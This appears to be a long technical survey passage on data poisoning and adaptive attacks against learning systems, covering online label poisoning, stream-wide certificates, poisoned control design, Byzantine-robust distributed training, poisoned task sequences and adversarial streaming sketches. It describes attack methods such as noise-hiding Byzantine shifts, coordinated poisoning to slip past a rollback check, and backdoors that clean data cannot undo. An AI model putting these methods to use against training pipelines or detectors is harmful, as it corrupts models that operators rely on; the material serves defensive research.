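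Margiotta, Goldt and Sanguinetti (2023), in *Attacks on Online Learners*, solve a simpler version of the problem exactly. A "teacher" model labels a stream of random inputs, and a "student" of the same design learns from the labels. The attacker replaces each label by a blend of the true label and a target label, and pays a price proportional to a constant C times the square of the blend. A low C means a strong attack. For a linear student and very large batches, the best attack moves the student a fraction

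d = 1/(C + 1)

of the way from the teacher to the target. The movement grows smoothly as C falls. But if the attacker's target is the exact reverse of the truth, the student's parameters end up at (1 − 2d) times the teacher's. Up to d = 0.5 the student classifies everything correctly, and beyond it everything wrongly. So accuracy collapses from 100 per cent to zero at C = 1, with no warning in the accuracy figures beforehand. An operator who watched the parameters instead would see the student move almost halfway to the target before a single prediction changed.

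Small batches help the attacker, because one blend can suit a single example better than it can suit many. At C = 1, a greedy attack moves the student 50 per cent of the way on large batches, 55 per cent on batches of ten and 75 per cent on single examples. Large batches give no protection if the attacker can choose a separate blend for every example. Clean data makes the attack harder. If the attacker can alter only a tenth of each large batch, the collapse comes at C = 0.1, so the attack has to be ten times as strong.

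Margiotta and colleagues found that greedy attacks did almost as well as all-knowing ones, which seems to contradict Zhang and colleagues. The likely reason is that Margiotta and colleagues let their greedy attacker calibrate how much weight to put on the model's next state. The best weight is proportional to the time the learner takes to forget, so the attacker accounts for the lasting effect of each step without planning ahead. The two papers also differ in what the attacker alters, labels in one and inputs in the other.

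Margiotta and colleagues found the same collapse with real images of digits and of cats and dogs, using four kinds of model. Two were large pre-trained networks in which only the last layer kept learning. Training also constantly pulled these networks' weights towards zero, which kept even the strongest attack from moving them all the way to the target, but also kept them from fully matching the teacher when there was no attack. None of the models had a defence that checked for poisoned labels.

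### A certificate for the whole stream

Bose and colleagues instead use the decision process to compute a certificate against adaptive attackers. The state is now the model θ alone. Each arriving point is poisoned with probability ε, in which case the attacker can choose any point from a permitted set, such as all points of length at most 1. The harm of being in state θ is ℓ(θ), and the attacker wants to maximise its long-run average.

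Computing the best attack directly would mean searching through all possible strategies. The certificate avoids this with an auxiliary function λ, which assigns a number to every possible model. Write θ′ for the model after the next update, and let

B = the maximum, over all θ and all permitted attack points, of ℓ(θ) + E[λ(θ′)] − λ(θ)

where E is the average over the chance of a clean or a poisoned point. Their Theorem 1 says that the long-run average harm is at most B, whichever function λ one picks. A bad choice gives a true but useless bound, and a good one comes close to what the best attack achieves.

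They prove this with duality, a tool from optimisation, but there is also an elementary argument, which makes it clear why the guarantee composes. By the definition of B, every update satisfies

ℓ(θ(t)) ≤ B + λ(θ(t)) − E[λ(θ(t+1))]

Add this up over T updates. The λ of each intermediate model appears twice, once with a plus and once with a minus, and cancels. What remains is that the total expected harm is at most

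T·B + λ(θ(0)) − E[λ(θ(T))]

If λ is never negative, the average harm is at most B + λ(θ(0))/T, and the last term shrinks to zero as the stream grows. λ behaves like stored energy. An update can do more harm than B only if it reduces λ, and an attacker can increase λ only through updates that do less harm than B. λ is therefore similar to a Lyapunov function, which engineers use to prove that a system stays within limits.

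Because the single-update inequality takes the maximum over all θ, it covers every model the attacker could have produced, unlike a batch guarantee. It therefore holds for every later update, whatever model that update starts from.

One dimension is enough to see the numbers. Let the learner move a tenth of the way towards each new point, let all clean data be 0, and let 5 per cent of points come from an attacker who may send anything between −1 and 1. Harm is the squared error, θ². Try λ(θ) = 7.5·θ². If the attacker sends z, the quantity to maximise works out as

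−0.425·θ² + 0.0675·θz + 0.00375·z²

Its largest value is about 0.0064, at z = 1 and θ ≈ 0.079 (or with both signs reversed). Therefore no attack, however adaptive, can make the average squared error exceed this value. Because λ is zero at the clean starting point θ = 0, this bound holds over the first hundred updates as well as in the long run.

An attacker who always sends 1 achieves 0.005, half from the shift in the mean and half from random variation around it. With λ(θ) = 5.263·θ² + 0.474·|θ|, the maximum is also exactly 0.005. Always sending 1 is therefore the best possible attack on this learner, and the earlier gap was due to the shape of λ.

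The certificate bounds the average squared error, but the error at any one moment can be much larger. Three poisoned points in a row take a clean model to 0.27, where the squared error is more than ten times the certified average. Such a run starts about once in 8,000 updates. Certifying the average is therefore the wrong choice when the attacker needs only a brief failure, such as a detector letting through a single exploit.

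The method can also expose a hidden weakness. Suppose a moving filter, which accepts anything within 1 of the current estimate, replaces the permitted range. Eleven poisoned points in a row would carry the estimate past 1, where the filter rejects all the clean data and the attacker can move the estimate away without limit. With 5 per cent of points poisoned, such a run would take an extremely long time to occur, so the average displacement looks safe, at 0.053. Over an endless stream, however, the run is certain to occur. The true long-run average is therefore infinite, and the method cannot certify a finite one for any λ.

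For more realistic learners, Bose and colleagues restrict λ to quadratic functions and search by computer for the best one. They do this for estimating a mean in many dimensions and for linear classifiers, which decide by a weighted sum of the input's features. The classifier learns only from examples near or beyond its decision boundary, so its update contains a yes-or-no step. They replace this step with a looser condition that a computer can optimise over, which keeps the bound valid but makes it less tight.

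They tested the classifier on pairs of classes from three image collections, with between 1 and 5 per cent of the data poisoned. A pre-trained network turned each image into a list of numbers, which they reduced to 30 before training the linear classifier on them. They chose the learning rate and the strength of regularisation on some pairs, such as 4 against 9, by weighing clean performance against the certificate, and tested on others, such as 1 against 7. In every case the harm from three kinds of simulated attack stayed below the certificate. The theorem guarantees this, so the gap between the best attack they tried and the certificate is more informative, because the true worst case lies somewhere within it.

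A further experiment used HelpSteer, a public collection of human ratings of chatbot answers. The learner was a linear reward model, which scores answers and could be used to steer a chatbot's training. With badly chosen settings, both the certificates and the simulated attacks showed large possible harm. Better settings reduced the harm shown by both. This is the closest the method comes to a language model, but the network that reads the text stays fixed, and training changes only the weights in a weighted sum of 30 numbers.

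The certificate also depends on knowing the clean data. Bose and colleagues compute it from a sample and assume that the clean distribution never changes, but many learners retrain because it does. Choosing the settings on similar tasks is a sensible substitute, but the resulting certificate holds only for those tasks, so its value is just a forecast for the new one.

### When the stability analysis itself uses poisoned data

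Engineers increasingly design controllers directly from recorded data, without first building a model of the machine. In *Data Poisoning Attacks Can Systematically Destabilize Data-Driven Control Synthesis*, Digge, Vanelli and colleagues (2026) show that an attacker can make the resulting control system unstable by altering only the stored measurements, without tampering with the machine. Neither the engineer nor the attacker knows the machine's equations, and the attacker does not know the design method either.

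Suppose that a machine's deviation from its set point follows x(k+1) = 0.5·x(k) + u(k), where u is the control signal. The machine is stable if each step multiplies the deviation by a number between −1 and 1. An attacker subtracts 2·x(k) from each recorded x(k+1), so the data now looks as if it came from a machine with −1.5 in place of 0.5. An engineer who uses this data to design a stabilising control signal u(k) = K·x(k) must choose K between 0.5 and 2.5. On the real machine, every such K gives a multiplier between 1 and 3, so deviations grow with each step.

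Digge and colleagues prove that, for linear systems of any size, if the attacker shifts the apparent dynamics by 2 or more in either direction, every controller that stabilises the apparent system destabilises the real one. With a smaller shift, at least one controller stabilises both, but the engineer has no particular reason to pick it. In a simulation of a chemical reactor with 15 recorded steps, the design software reported success, but the real system diverged.

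The attacker in this theorem can rewrite all the stored states, much more than a 5 per cent share. In the simulation, the version of the attack that produces one continuous false record made the recorded states grow far beyond their true values within a few steps, so a simple check on their size might have caught it. The result still matters for learners on data streams, because an operator might estimate the gain of a feedback loop, or the λ of a certificate, from the same stream that the attacker can influence. A proof of stability based on that estimate may not apply to the real system.

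### What deep networks may lack

Bose and colleagues leave deep networks to future work. Their certificate needs an exact description of the update, including any state the training method carries between steps, such as a running average of past gradients. This description is available in principle for a network trained from a published recipe. But the maximum over all θ would be hard to compute, because it runs over millions or billions of parameters and the function being maximised has no convenient shape. Bose and colleagues suggest that AI systems might search for suitable functions, since such systems have already found Lyapunov functions for other problems. A candidate λ would still need a proof that the inequality holds everywhere.

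A harder problem is that clean data may exert no restoring force on a network with a backdoor. Clean data pulls a shifted mean back because the shifted mean fits it worse. A network with a backdoor, however, may fit clean data as well as one without, since the trigger never appears in that data. In that case both networks are at or near a minimum of the clean loss, and the gradient on clean data doesn't push the first towards the second. The single-minimum condition of Cui and colleagues then fails, and the minima differ in whether the network has a backdoor, which is the difference that matters for security.

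Measuring the distance between networks by their predictions instead of their parameters removes part of the difficulty, because two networks with very different parameters but the same predictions then count as the same. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) uses this approach for retraining loops and models the data as depending on the network's predictions. For backdoors, the distance would have to include predictions on inputs that contain the trigger, and the defender usually does not know the trigger.

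A designer can also supply the restoring force by moving the parameters a fraction p of the way back to a trusted copy after every update. This multiplies the distance between two models pulled towards the same copy by 1 − p, whatever the shape of the loss. If a gradient step has L = 1.01, a pull of 2 per cent brings the product L(1 − p) down to about 0.99, and the loop contracts. It is difficult to do this without undoing the learning. A fine-tuning run of 1,000 such steps has a bound of 1.01 to the power 1,000, or about 21,000, so a single pull at the end would have to remove more than 99.99 per cent of the change to guarantee contraction, and almost nothing learned in the run would remain. A pull at every step can be small, but it ties the model to the trusted copy throughout, and the copy becomes more out of date with every change in the honest data.

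## Proofs that protection in each round can fail across rounds

An attacker who pushes a model in the same direction at every update keeps it some distance from where it should be, even if honest data pulls it back. That distance depends on how large a push the defence lets through each time. The sharpest results on this come from distributed training, in which many computers train one model together.

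### Robust averages

In each round of distributed training, a server sends the current model to n workers. Each worker computes a gradient on a sample of its own data, and the server averages the gradients to update the model. In federated learning, the workers may be phones that keep their data private, so the server can't check how a worker produced its gradient. Researchers call a worker that may send anything "Byzantine". A single Byzantine worker can move a plain average arbitrarily far by sending a large enough vector.

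The usual defence is to replace the average with a rule that tolerates outliers. The coordinate-wise median takes the middle of the workers' values for each entry in the gradient. The trimmed mean drops the largest and smallest values for each entry, removing as many from each end as there may be bad workers, and averages the rest. Krum selects the gradient closest to most of the others.

Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2021), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, showed that some of these rules reduce accuracy even when every worker is honest. They used an imbalanced version of the MNIST digits, in which half of the images belonged to one class, a quarter to the next, and so on. With 16 honest workers, models trained with median-based rules reached only 75 per cent accuracy, because they learned the two most common classes while the rules treated the other eight as outliers.

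### Hiding in the noise

Honest gradients differ from one another because each worker uses a small sample, and a time-coupled attack sends bad values that fall within this normal variation. Suppose that many workers estimate a single number, that honest estimates are normally distributed around the true gradient with standard deviation σ, and that a fifth of the workers are bad. If every bad worker sends a value 0.5σ above the true gradient, the median rises by 0.32σ. The bad values don't look unusual, since about three in ten honest workers send something higher. Sending a million instead would raise the median by the same 0.32σ, so within a single round the median limits the bad workers' influence as intended.

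Now suppose the loss is μx²/2, with slope μx and its minimum at zero. If the bad workers repeat their shift in every round, the model settles where the true slope cancels the shift, 0.32σ/μ from the minimum. In the error recursion, a step size of η gives L = 1 − ημ and b = 0.32ησ, so the ceiling b/(1 − L) is also 0.32σ/μ. Smaller steps average out the noise from honest workers, but they only slow the drift towards this ceiling.

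Two attacks published in 2019 and 2020 work this way against real networks. Karimireddy and colleagues asked whether a better rule for combining each round's gradients could stop them.

### What a server loses by ignoring names

Their answer is a theorem about every method whose result would stay the same if someone shuffled the workers' names separately in each round. The median, the trimmed mean and Krum all belong to this class. So does a server that remembers its own past steps but keeps no record of who sent what. For any such method there is a problem on which

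E[f(x(t))] − f(x*) ≥ c·δσ²/μ

Here f is the loss on honest data, x* is the model that minimises it, and x(t) is the model after t rounds. E is an average over the random draws, and c is a positive constant. δ is the share of bad workers, and σ² is the upper bound on the variance of an honest gradient. The curvature μ is the lowest rate at which the slope of the loss changes.

The theorem establishes an error floor, although Karimireddy and colleagues sometimes describe the result as divergence. For a given curvature μ, the floor doesn't rise with the number of rounds. But it rises without limit as μ approaches zero, doubling each time μ halves. A learner may therefore end up only slightly wrong if the loss is strongly curved, but very far off if it is nearly flat.

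The proof compares two situations that the server can't tell apart, here with μ = 1, σ = 1 and δ = 0.24. In the first, every worker is honest, and each gradient equals x with probability 96 per cent and x − 5 with probability 4 per cent. The average gradient is x − 0.2, so the best model is 0.2. In the second, honest gradients always equal x, so the best model is 0, but in each round some bad workers send x − 5, as many as would have done so by chance in the first situation. The server receives the same gradients either way, so whatever model it produces is at least 0.1 from the best model in at least one of the two situations.

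The imitation fails if the random draw ever requires more of the rare gradients than there are bad workers. To make that unlikely, the theorem requires δn to be at least 4(1 + log t). With δ = 0.24, that means at least 171 workers for 10,000 rounds and 247 for a million, so the result still applies to long training runs.

If we know which worker sent each value, we can easily tell the two situations apart. In the first, every worker sends x − 5 about once in 25 rounds. In the second, the bad workers send it about once in six rounds on average, and the others never do.

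### Averaging each worker over time

Karimireddy and colleagues' repair uses those names. Each worker sends a running average of its gradients, called its momentum, instead of the latest gradient:

m(i) ← (1 − a)·m(i) + a·g(i)

where g(i) is worker i's new gradient and a is a small weight. Honest noise differs from round to round and largely cancels in this average, but a shift that always points the same way does not. With a = 0.01, the noise in an honest worker's average is about a fourteenth of σ. A bad worker whose average is off by half of the original σ now stands seven standard deviations away from the truth. In the example above, the most that the bad workers can move the median falls from 0.32σ to 0.023σ, whatever they send.

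Karimireddy and colleagues prove that, in general, any rule limited to a single round has a squared error of at least order δρ², where ρ² is the expected squared distance between two honest messages. A better single-round rule cannot get below this bound, so the only way left to reduce the error is to make honest messages more alike.

The server then combines the averages by centred clipping. It starts from the previous round's result v and computes

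v + (1/n)·Σ (m(i) − v)·min(1, τ/|m(i) − v|)

so any message further than τ from v counts as if it were at distance τ. One worker can therefore move the result by at most τ/n. Unlike the centroid detector, which rejects honest data once its sphere has moved too far, clipping keeps a distant honest message pulling, only less strongly. Clipping alone is still no cure for time-coupled attacks, because it ignores names, and in tests without momentum its accuracy fell along with that of the other rules.

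With momentum and a suitable robust rule, the squared slope of the loss, averaged over T rounds, is at most of order

√( (σ²/T)·(1/n + δ) )

This goes to zero as T grows, so there is no longer a floor. The attack still slows training. If ten of 100 workers are bad, the bracket is 0.11 instead of 0.01, so reaching the same accuracy takes roughly eleven times as many rounds. Adding workers shrinks 1/n but not δ. A more elaborate form of momentum improves the dependence on T from T^(−1/2) to T^(−2/3). The steps also have to be small, because old gradients are useful only while the model has not moved far from where the workers computed them.

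The loss need not be convex, so the result can apply to neural networks, which most proofs in control theory do not cover. But a slope near zero means only that training has settled, and the resulting network could still have a backdoor. Karimireddy and colleagues treat backdoors as a different problem and do not address them. They also assume all honest workers draw their data from the same distribution.

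To test the repair, they trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 with 25 workers for 100 passes through the data. Five workers were bad in three of the four attacks, and eleven in the fourth. Momentum generally helped every rule, and centred clipping with momentum did best in almost all cases. Against the two time-coupled attacks, it did almost as well as training with no attacker. The proof for centred clipping has a constant of 4,000 in its error bound. It covers at most 10 per cent bad workers, so these tests, with 20 and 44 per cent, are evidence about conditions it doesn't cover.

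### Attackers who take turns

The repair assumes that the same workers are bad throughout. Karimireddy and colleagues state that if different workers can be bad in each round, a worker's identity carries no information, and their lower bound applies to every method. They suggest registering all participants, which stops one person from posing as many. Registration would not stop an attacker who takes over different honest machines at different times, and many data streams come from people who never register. It remains common to assume that the bad workers stay the same. For example, *Accelerating Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning with Compressed Communication via Double Momentum* (2026) still divides the workers into fixed honest and Byzantine sets.

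Dorfman, Yehya and Levy (2024), in *Dynamic Byzantine-Robust Learning*, studied the case in between, where the set of attackers changes in some rounds but not all. Momentum is fragile in this setting. For a run of T rounds, the theory requires each worker to average its gradients over about √T rounds, so a worker that has become honest again keeps sending an average that contains its old false gradients. By taking turns, attackers can contaminate every worker's average at once, and the set of attackers needs to change in only about √T rounds for this to work.

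Their own method, DynaBRO, gets its averages from within a single round. The server draws a random number J, which is 1 with probability 1/2, 2 with probability 1/4, 3 with probability 1/8 and so on. Each worker computes 2^J gradients of the same model. Write A(j) for the robust average that the server gets when each worker first averages 2^j of its gradients. The server then steps along

A(0) + 2^J·(A(J) − A(J−1))

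Because the factor 2^J cancels the probability of drawing J, the expression equals, on average, A(0) + (A(1) − A(0)) + (A(2) − A(1)) + …. The server ignores the correction when 2^J exceeds T, so the sum is finite, and everything cancels except its last and most accurate term. The result has as little bias as if every worker had averaged about T gradients in every round, but the expected number per round is only about log T.

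If workers turn bad partway through a round, A(J) and A(J−1) may lie further apart than honest noise allows, and the server then uses A(0) alone. Dorfman and colleagues prove that D such rounds add an error proportional to D/T, up to logarithmic factors. The method converges whenever D grows more slowly than T, and it keeps its usual rate for up to about √T such rounds, which is 1,000 in a run of a million, ignoring constants. If every round is like this, no convergence guarantee remains, in agreement with Karimireddy and colleagues. Changes between rounds add no error, because the server keeps no worker's history from one round to the next. The proof requires a stronger assumption, that every honest gradient stays within a fixed distance of the true one. It also requires that fewer than half of the workers are bad at any moment.

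Dorfman and colleagues ran a test on MNIST with 17 workers, 8 of them bad, and drew a new bad group at random every K rounds. Momentum with a = 0.01, which averages over about 100 rounds, failed at K = 100. With a = 0.1 it still worked well at K = 20. DynaBRO's accuracy stayed about the same at every K from 5 upwards. On CIFAR-10, where workers turned bad at random for limited periods, momentum did slightly better than DynaBRO in the mildest of three settings and much worse in the other two. These tests left out the check for changes within a round, so they provide little evidence of how well that check works in practice.

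Even if no worker ever changes sides, the mixture can change when only some of them take part in each round. Maric and Abbas (2026), in *Temporal Exposure to Byzantine Vulnerability Under Intermittent Participation in Federated Learning*, calculate how this risk adds up. If a round has a probability P of containing too many bad workers for the rule's guarantee, and rounds are independent, the probability that this happens at least once in W rounds is

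1 − (1 − P)^W

which approaches 1 for any positive P. Suppose that a tenth of a large population is bad, that ten workers take part each time, and that the guarantee needs a bad share below half. P is then about one in 610, and over 1,000 rounds the guarantee lapses at least once with a probability of about 80 per cent. With 20 workers per round, P falls to about one in 140,000. An attacker can also choose when to appear. If bad workers take part five times as often as honest ones, a tenth of the population makes up 36 per cent of the average round.

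Maric and Abbas stress that a guarantee can lapse without the model failing. The damage from a bad round depends on the aggregation rule. A bad majority can move a median anywhere, but one step of centred clipping never moves the result by more than the clipping radius τ, even if every message is false. If the loss has enough curvature, later honest rounds then undo most of the damage.

### Sensitivity that grows with the number of steps

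Curvature also determines whether a robust rule makes a long training run sensitive to small changes in the data. In *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning*, Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues (2026) use Hardt and colleagues' method to compare two training runs whose honest data differs in one example, with the attacker present in both. They study how far apart the two models' losses can be on any input. A large gap means the model may do much worse on new data than on its training data.

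They analyse a rule that averages the n − f gradients that agree best with one another, where f is the number of bad workers. If those workers compute real gradients on poisoned data, each worker has m examples, no gradient is longer than C, the step size is η and the loss is convex, then the gap after T steps is at most

2ηC²T·( f/(n − f) + 1/((n − f)m) )

The first term comes from the bad workers, and the second is the ordinary effect of changing one example. With 15 workers and 1,000 examples each, a single poisoned worker raises the bound about a thousandfold. Both terms grow with T. If the loss also has curvature of at least μ everywhere, 1/μ replaces T in the bound, because each update then shrinks the differences left by earlier ones.

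Boudou and colleagues prove that the growth with T can happen. In a simplified version of their example, three workers train a single number θ on linear losses. Their gradients are 0, −1 and 0.99, and the attacker controls one of the last two workers. The rule averages the closest pair, 0 and 0.99, so with a step size of 0.01 θ reaches −4.95 after 1,000 steps. If one of the first worker's ten examples is changed so that the worker's gradient becomes −0.1, the closest pair is −0.1 and −1, and θ reaches +5.5 instead. With a plain average, the same change would have moved θ by only a third of a unit. The robust rule limits the influence of outliers by selecting which gradients to average, and one honest example can change that selection in every round.

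Byzantine workers can do even more harm because they can watch the training and switch tactics when they notice a difference. Boudou and colleagues prove that when at least a third of the workers are bad, the worst Byzantine attack produces a larger gap than any poisoning attack, and the ratio between the two gaps grows as the bad share approaches half. In simulations with 15 workers, the Byzantine attack did more damage than the poisoning attack for every number of bad workers from one to seven.

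This distinction is less reassuring for data streams than it looks, because the poisoners in these proofs are oblivious, whereas on a stream they can be adaptive. Boudou and colleagues also note an earlier result that, when honest workers draw fresh data at every step, poisoning and Byzantine attacks lead to comparable errors on new data in the long run.

### Poisoning a sequence of tasks

A server that collects gradients at least knows which worker sent each one. A continual learner may know only the order in which its tasks arrived. Hu and Duan analyse learners that choose the new model w(t) by minimising

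(average loss on task t) + ½·(w − w(t−1))ᵀ·H(t)·(w − w(t−1))

The matrix H(t) sets how strongly the penalty keeps the model near its predecessor, and this strength can differ between directions. A very large H(t) freezes the model, which has the same effect as rejecting the task.

They sort attacks by frequency, size and pattern. An attack is bounded if the expected squared change to a task grows more slowly than the number of tasks T, and shifted if the changes have a non-zero average. When every clean task comes from the same distribution, this gives four regimes.

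| Poisoned tasks | Size | Shifted? | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Constant share | Bounded | Yes | No guarantee of convergence |
| Constant share | Unbounded | Yes or no | No guarantee of convergence |
| Finite number | Unbounded | Yes or no | Converges with task-to-task verification |
| Constant share | Bounded | No | Converges, faster with the robust-feature defence |

One dimension is enough to prove the negative results. Let each task supply one noisy measurement of a true value w*, and let the attacker add Δ to every measurement. The average error then follows

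error(t) = c·error(t−1) + (1 − c)·Δ

where c lies between 0 and 1 and rises with the penalty. If the learner keeps moving, the error tends to Δ whatever the penalty. If the penalty grows so fast that the learner stops moving, part of its starting error stays for ever. A stronger penalty only slows the attack, just as a longer memory only slowed the attack on the centroid detector. Here too the failure is an error floor, of size Δ, and a small enough Δ may be tolerable.

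The learner's estimate is in effect a weighted average of T measurements, and averaging divides the variance of the noise by at most T. An attacker who can make unbounded changes that average zero can cancel that benefit by adding noise whose variance grows in proportion to T.

### Detecting a few large attacks

If only a few tasks are poisoned, the learner can try to reject them. An obvious test is whether a task moves the model unusually far, but a clean task also moves the model a long way when it corrects the effect of earlier poison. Hu and Duan's task-to-task verification therefore combines the last two moves so that everything before them cancels. In the one-dimensional example with a constant penalty,

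(latest move) − c·(previous move) = (1 − c)·(y(t) − y(t−1))

where y(t) is the measurement from task t. The score thus compares the two latest tasks directly, however badly earlier attacks have shifted the model. If it is too high, the learner can't tell which of the two tasks is poisoned, so it discards both and returns to the model before them.

For linear regression with poisoned labels, Hu and Duan prove that the final squared error is at most of order K²/(εT), where T is the number of tasks, K the number that are poisoned, and ε the permitted probability of a false alarm. Without further assumptions about the noise, the detection threshold has to be high, about 45 times the typical score of clean tasks when T = 100 and ε = 0.05. For fixed ε, an undetected attack can be of order √T. But the learner averages over all T tasks, so K such attacks move its estimate by about K/√T, which gives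 a squared error of about K²/T.

The one-dimensional formula also suggests a way round the check. An attacker adds the same large shift to several tasks in a row. The first triggers an alarm, and the learner rolls back. The learner then no longer has two stored moves to compare, so it accepts the next poisoned task provisionally. The task after that carries the same shift, so the score is low and the learner keeps both. The proof treats each poisoned task's effect on the score separately, and it doesn't seem to rule out such coordination.

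The experiments did not include such an attack. Hu and Duan split CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, each into 100 tasks of 500 images and poisoned ten tasks chosen at random. For CIFAR-100, a fixed pre-trained network turned each image into 768 numbers, and only a linear classifier on top kept learning. The attack was not subtle, since it added 10 to all 768 numbers. The detection score rose sharply at every attack. Test accuracy stayed close to that of a run without attacks, so an operator who watched only accuracy would have missed them. On CIFAR-10, with a small network trained from scratch, the check also caught every attack.

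### Frequent noise without a direction

The robust-feature defence is for attackers who can poison every task but whose changes average to zero. Such an attacker does the most damage by concentrating the noise in the direction where the learner is most sensitive. The defence calculates this worst case before each update and raises the penalty in the most sensitive directions until no direction in the protected group is more sensitive than the others. The error falls in proportion to 1/T with either this defence or a standard penalty, but with the standard penalty a single direction with little data can make the error fall from a very high level. Hu and Duan prove the improvement for a special case of linear regression in which the group of protected directions stays the same over time.

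On CIFAR-100, where the attacker could poison all 100 tasks, the defence recovered part of the lost accuracy and sped up learning. However, these attackers are at a disadvantage because their changes must cancel out. A real attacker could instead push consistently in one direction, in which case the first row of the table applies.

The tests also included iCaRL, which stores a few old examples of each class and mixes them into later training. Under the ten large attacks, it did better than a standard penalty method because its clean stored examples kept the model from fully fitting the poisoned task. When the attacker could poison every task, iCaRL did worse.

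### How far the impossibility reaches

Hu and Duan's negative theorem doesn't imply that learners with such penalties fail on every problem, or that every other kind of learner fails on the problems where they do.

In the proof, the attacker adds Δ to every measurement. The resulting stream is identical to a clean stream whose true value is w* + Δ, so no learner could find w* from it. Only outside information would help, such as a few examples the attacker could not alter.

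The learner can limit the damage better when the attacker reaches only a minority of tasks. Suppose that a randomly chosen tenth of the measurements are too high by ten standard deviations of the honest noise. A learner whose penalties don't depend on the data ends up about one standard deviation too high on average. If it instead stores every measurement and takes the median, it ends up only 0.14 standard deviations too high. This error remains however many tasks there are, but the attacker can't increase it by making the shift larger. To take the median, the learner has to keep a separate result for each task, an idea that defences based on voting over time periods take further.

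## Theory of streams chosen in response to the algorithm's outputs

A learner that keeps a separate result for every task needs more memory as the stream grows. Streaming algorithms avoid this by reading the data once and keeping only a short summary, for example to estimate how many different visitors a website has had. Most of them make random choices, and the usual proofs that they work assume an oblivious adversary, who fixes the whole stream in advance. These proofs don't cover an adaptive adversary, who chooses the stream in response to the algorithm's outputs, and some of the algorithms fail against one.

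### How answers reveal random choices

F2 is the sum of the squares of all item counts in a stream. If three items have appeared 3, 2 and 1 times, F2 is 14. The AMS sketch, a classic method for estimating F2, gives every possible item a random sign, plus or minus one. It adds an item's sign to a running total Z whenever the item arrives, and reports Z² as its estimate. On any fixed stream, the average of Z² over all choices of signs is exactly F2, because the cross terms between different items cancel. The full version averages many such estimates to reduce the random error.

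*A Framework for Adversarially Robust Streaming Algorithms* (Ben-Eliezer, Jayaram and colleagues, 2020) describes an attacker who breaks this method by watching the estimates. The attacker inserts a new item once. The true F2 rises by 1, while the estimate changes by 2Zs + 1, where s is the item's sign. If the estimate rises by less than 1, s and Z must have opposite signs, and the attacker inserts the item again. Items that pull Z towards zero are therefore inserted twice, and the others once. After 1,000 new items the true F2 is about 2,500, but Z is still within a few units of zero and the estimate rarely exceeds 50. Averaging t totals only delays the failure, because the number of items the attack needs grows in proportion to t.

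A stream can also depend on the algorithm's outputs by accident. Hassidim, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarially Robust Streaming Algorithms via Differential Privacy*, give the example of a large system in which one part analyses data from another part and also influences it.

Ben-Eliezer and colleagues describe the problem as a game between an adversary and an algorithm. In each round, the adversary chooses the next item using all earlier items and answers, then the algorithm updates its memory and publishes a new answer. The adversary wins if any answer is wrong by more than a permitted percentage. A deterministic algorithm that is correct on every stream cannot lose, since it has no random choices to reveal. But for F2, or for counting distinct items, such an algorithm needs memory proportional to the number of possible items.

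In this game the correct answer includes the attacker's own items, so an algorithm that wins will count fake visitors as accurately as real ones. The theory is about whether a summary stays accurate for the whole stream, including the poison, whereas Bose and colleagues' certificate bounds the harm that adaptive poison can do to a model.

### Using each copy once

Ben-Eliezer and colleagues also give a general repair, called sketch switching. To keep the published answer within 10 per cent of the truth, it works as follows:

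1. Start many copies of an ordinary algorithm, each with its own random choices and accurate to 1.25 per cent on fixed streams. Feed every item to all of them.
2. Compare the published answer, out of the adversary's sight, with the current estimate of the first unused copy.
3. As long as the two agree to within 5 per cent, publish the old answer again.
4. When they differ by more, publish that copy's estimate, retire the copy, and continue with the next one.

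The adversary learns nothing about a copy's random choices until the algorithm publishes that copy's estimate and then retires the copy. While the published answer stays the same, a given adversary's next moves are already determined. Each copy therefore processes what is effectively a fixed stream until it is retired, so the ordinary proof applies to it.

The number of copies depends on how many times the true value can change noticeably, which Ben-Eliezer and colleagues call the flip number. If items are only added, a count that goes from one to a million can grow by 10 per cent at most 145 times, however long the stream is. The proof uses finer thresholds, for which the method needs at most about 1,100 copies. The guarantee composes over time because the chance that any copy fails is at most the sum of the copies' individual chances of failure. If each fails with probability at most one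 in 110,000, the whole sequence of answers is correct with probability at least 99 per cent.

The same paper gives a method that needs only one copy. Since the published answer changes rarely, the adversary can see relatively few sequences of answers, and each sequence leads a given adversary to one particular stream. If the copy has only a tiny chance of failing on any fixed stream, it very probably works on all of these streams at once.

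Both methods need much more memory when items can also leave the stream. An attacker can repeatedly insert and delete the same item, so that the number of distinct items alternates between 0 and 1 and every update uses up a copy.

### When adaptivity is expensive

For some problems, any algorithm that handles streams chosen in response to its outputs needs much more memory than one that handles only streams fixed in advance. Kaplan, Mansour and colleagues (2021) proved this in *Separating Adaptive Streaming from Oblivious Streaming* using adaptive data analysis, which studies how to answer questions about a population from a sample when each question may depend on earlier answers.

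Suppose an analyst has a sample of 1,000 people and asks about 1,000 random yes-or-no properties, each of which holds for half the population. For each property, the analyst records whether more or less than half the sample has it. Finally, the analyst asks what share of people match the sample's majority answer on most of the properties. The share is about 50 per cent in the population but about 79 per cent in the sample, because each person in the sample helped determine the majority answers and so is slightly more likely than not to match each one. If the analyst had fixed all the questions beforehand, the sample's answer to every one would have been within a few percentage points of the population's.

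Kaplan and colleagues turn this into a streaming problem. The first part of the stream supplies data points, and the rest spells out questions about them. On a fixed stream the algorithm can answer from a small random sample of the points. On an adaptive one the questions can exploit that sample. The proof also has to rule out every cleverer algorithm. An algorithm with little memory has no room for many details of individual data points, so if its answers are right for those points, they are also right for the population the points came from. Such an algorithm would therefore answer more adaptive questions than is possible. (The known limits assumed an analyst who hides information with encryption that is hard to break in reasonable time. Kaplan and colleagues replaced it with encryption that is secure against anyone with limited memory, including the streaming algorithm.)

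They prove that for every w there is a problem that requires at least w units of memory on adaptive streams but only about (log w)² on fixed ones. The streams are on the order of w⁵ items long. Ignoring constants, w = 1,000 gives a stream of about 10¹⁵ items, which requires at least 1,000 units of memory if it is adaptive and about 100 if it is fixed. The gap becomes large only on streams longer than any real system will process, although a particular algorithm may fail on much shorter ones, as the AMS sketch does.

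The number of samples needed for adaptive data analysis is now almost settled. Suppose an analyst asks 10,000 adaptive questions and wants every answer to be accurate to within one percentage point. Ignoring logarithmic factors, using fresh data for each question takes 100 million samples, and the best earlier method took a million. *Adaptive Data Analysis and Adversarial Robustness on Insertion-Deletion Streams* (Gribelyuk, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reduces this to about 20,000. Its method answers k questions to within α using about √k/α + 1/α² samples, which nearly matches the known lower bound.

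### New randomness during the stream

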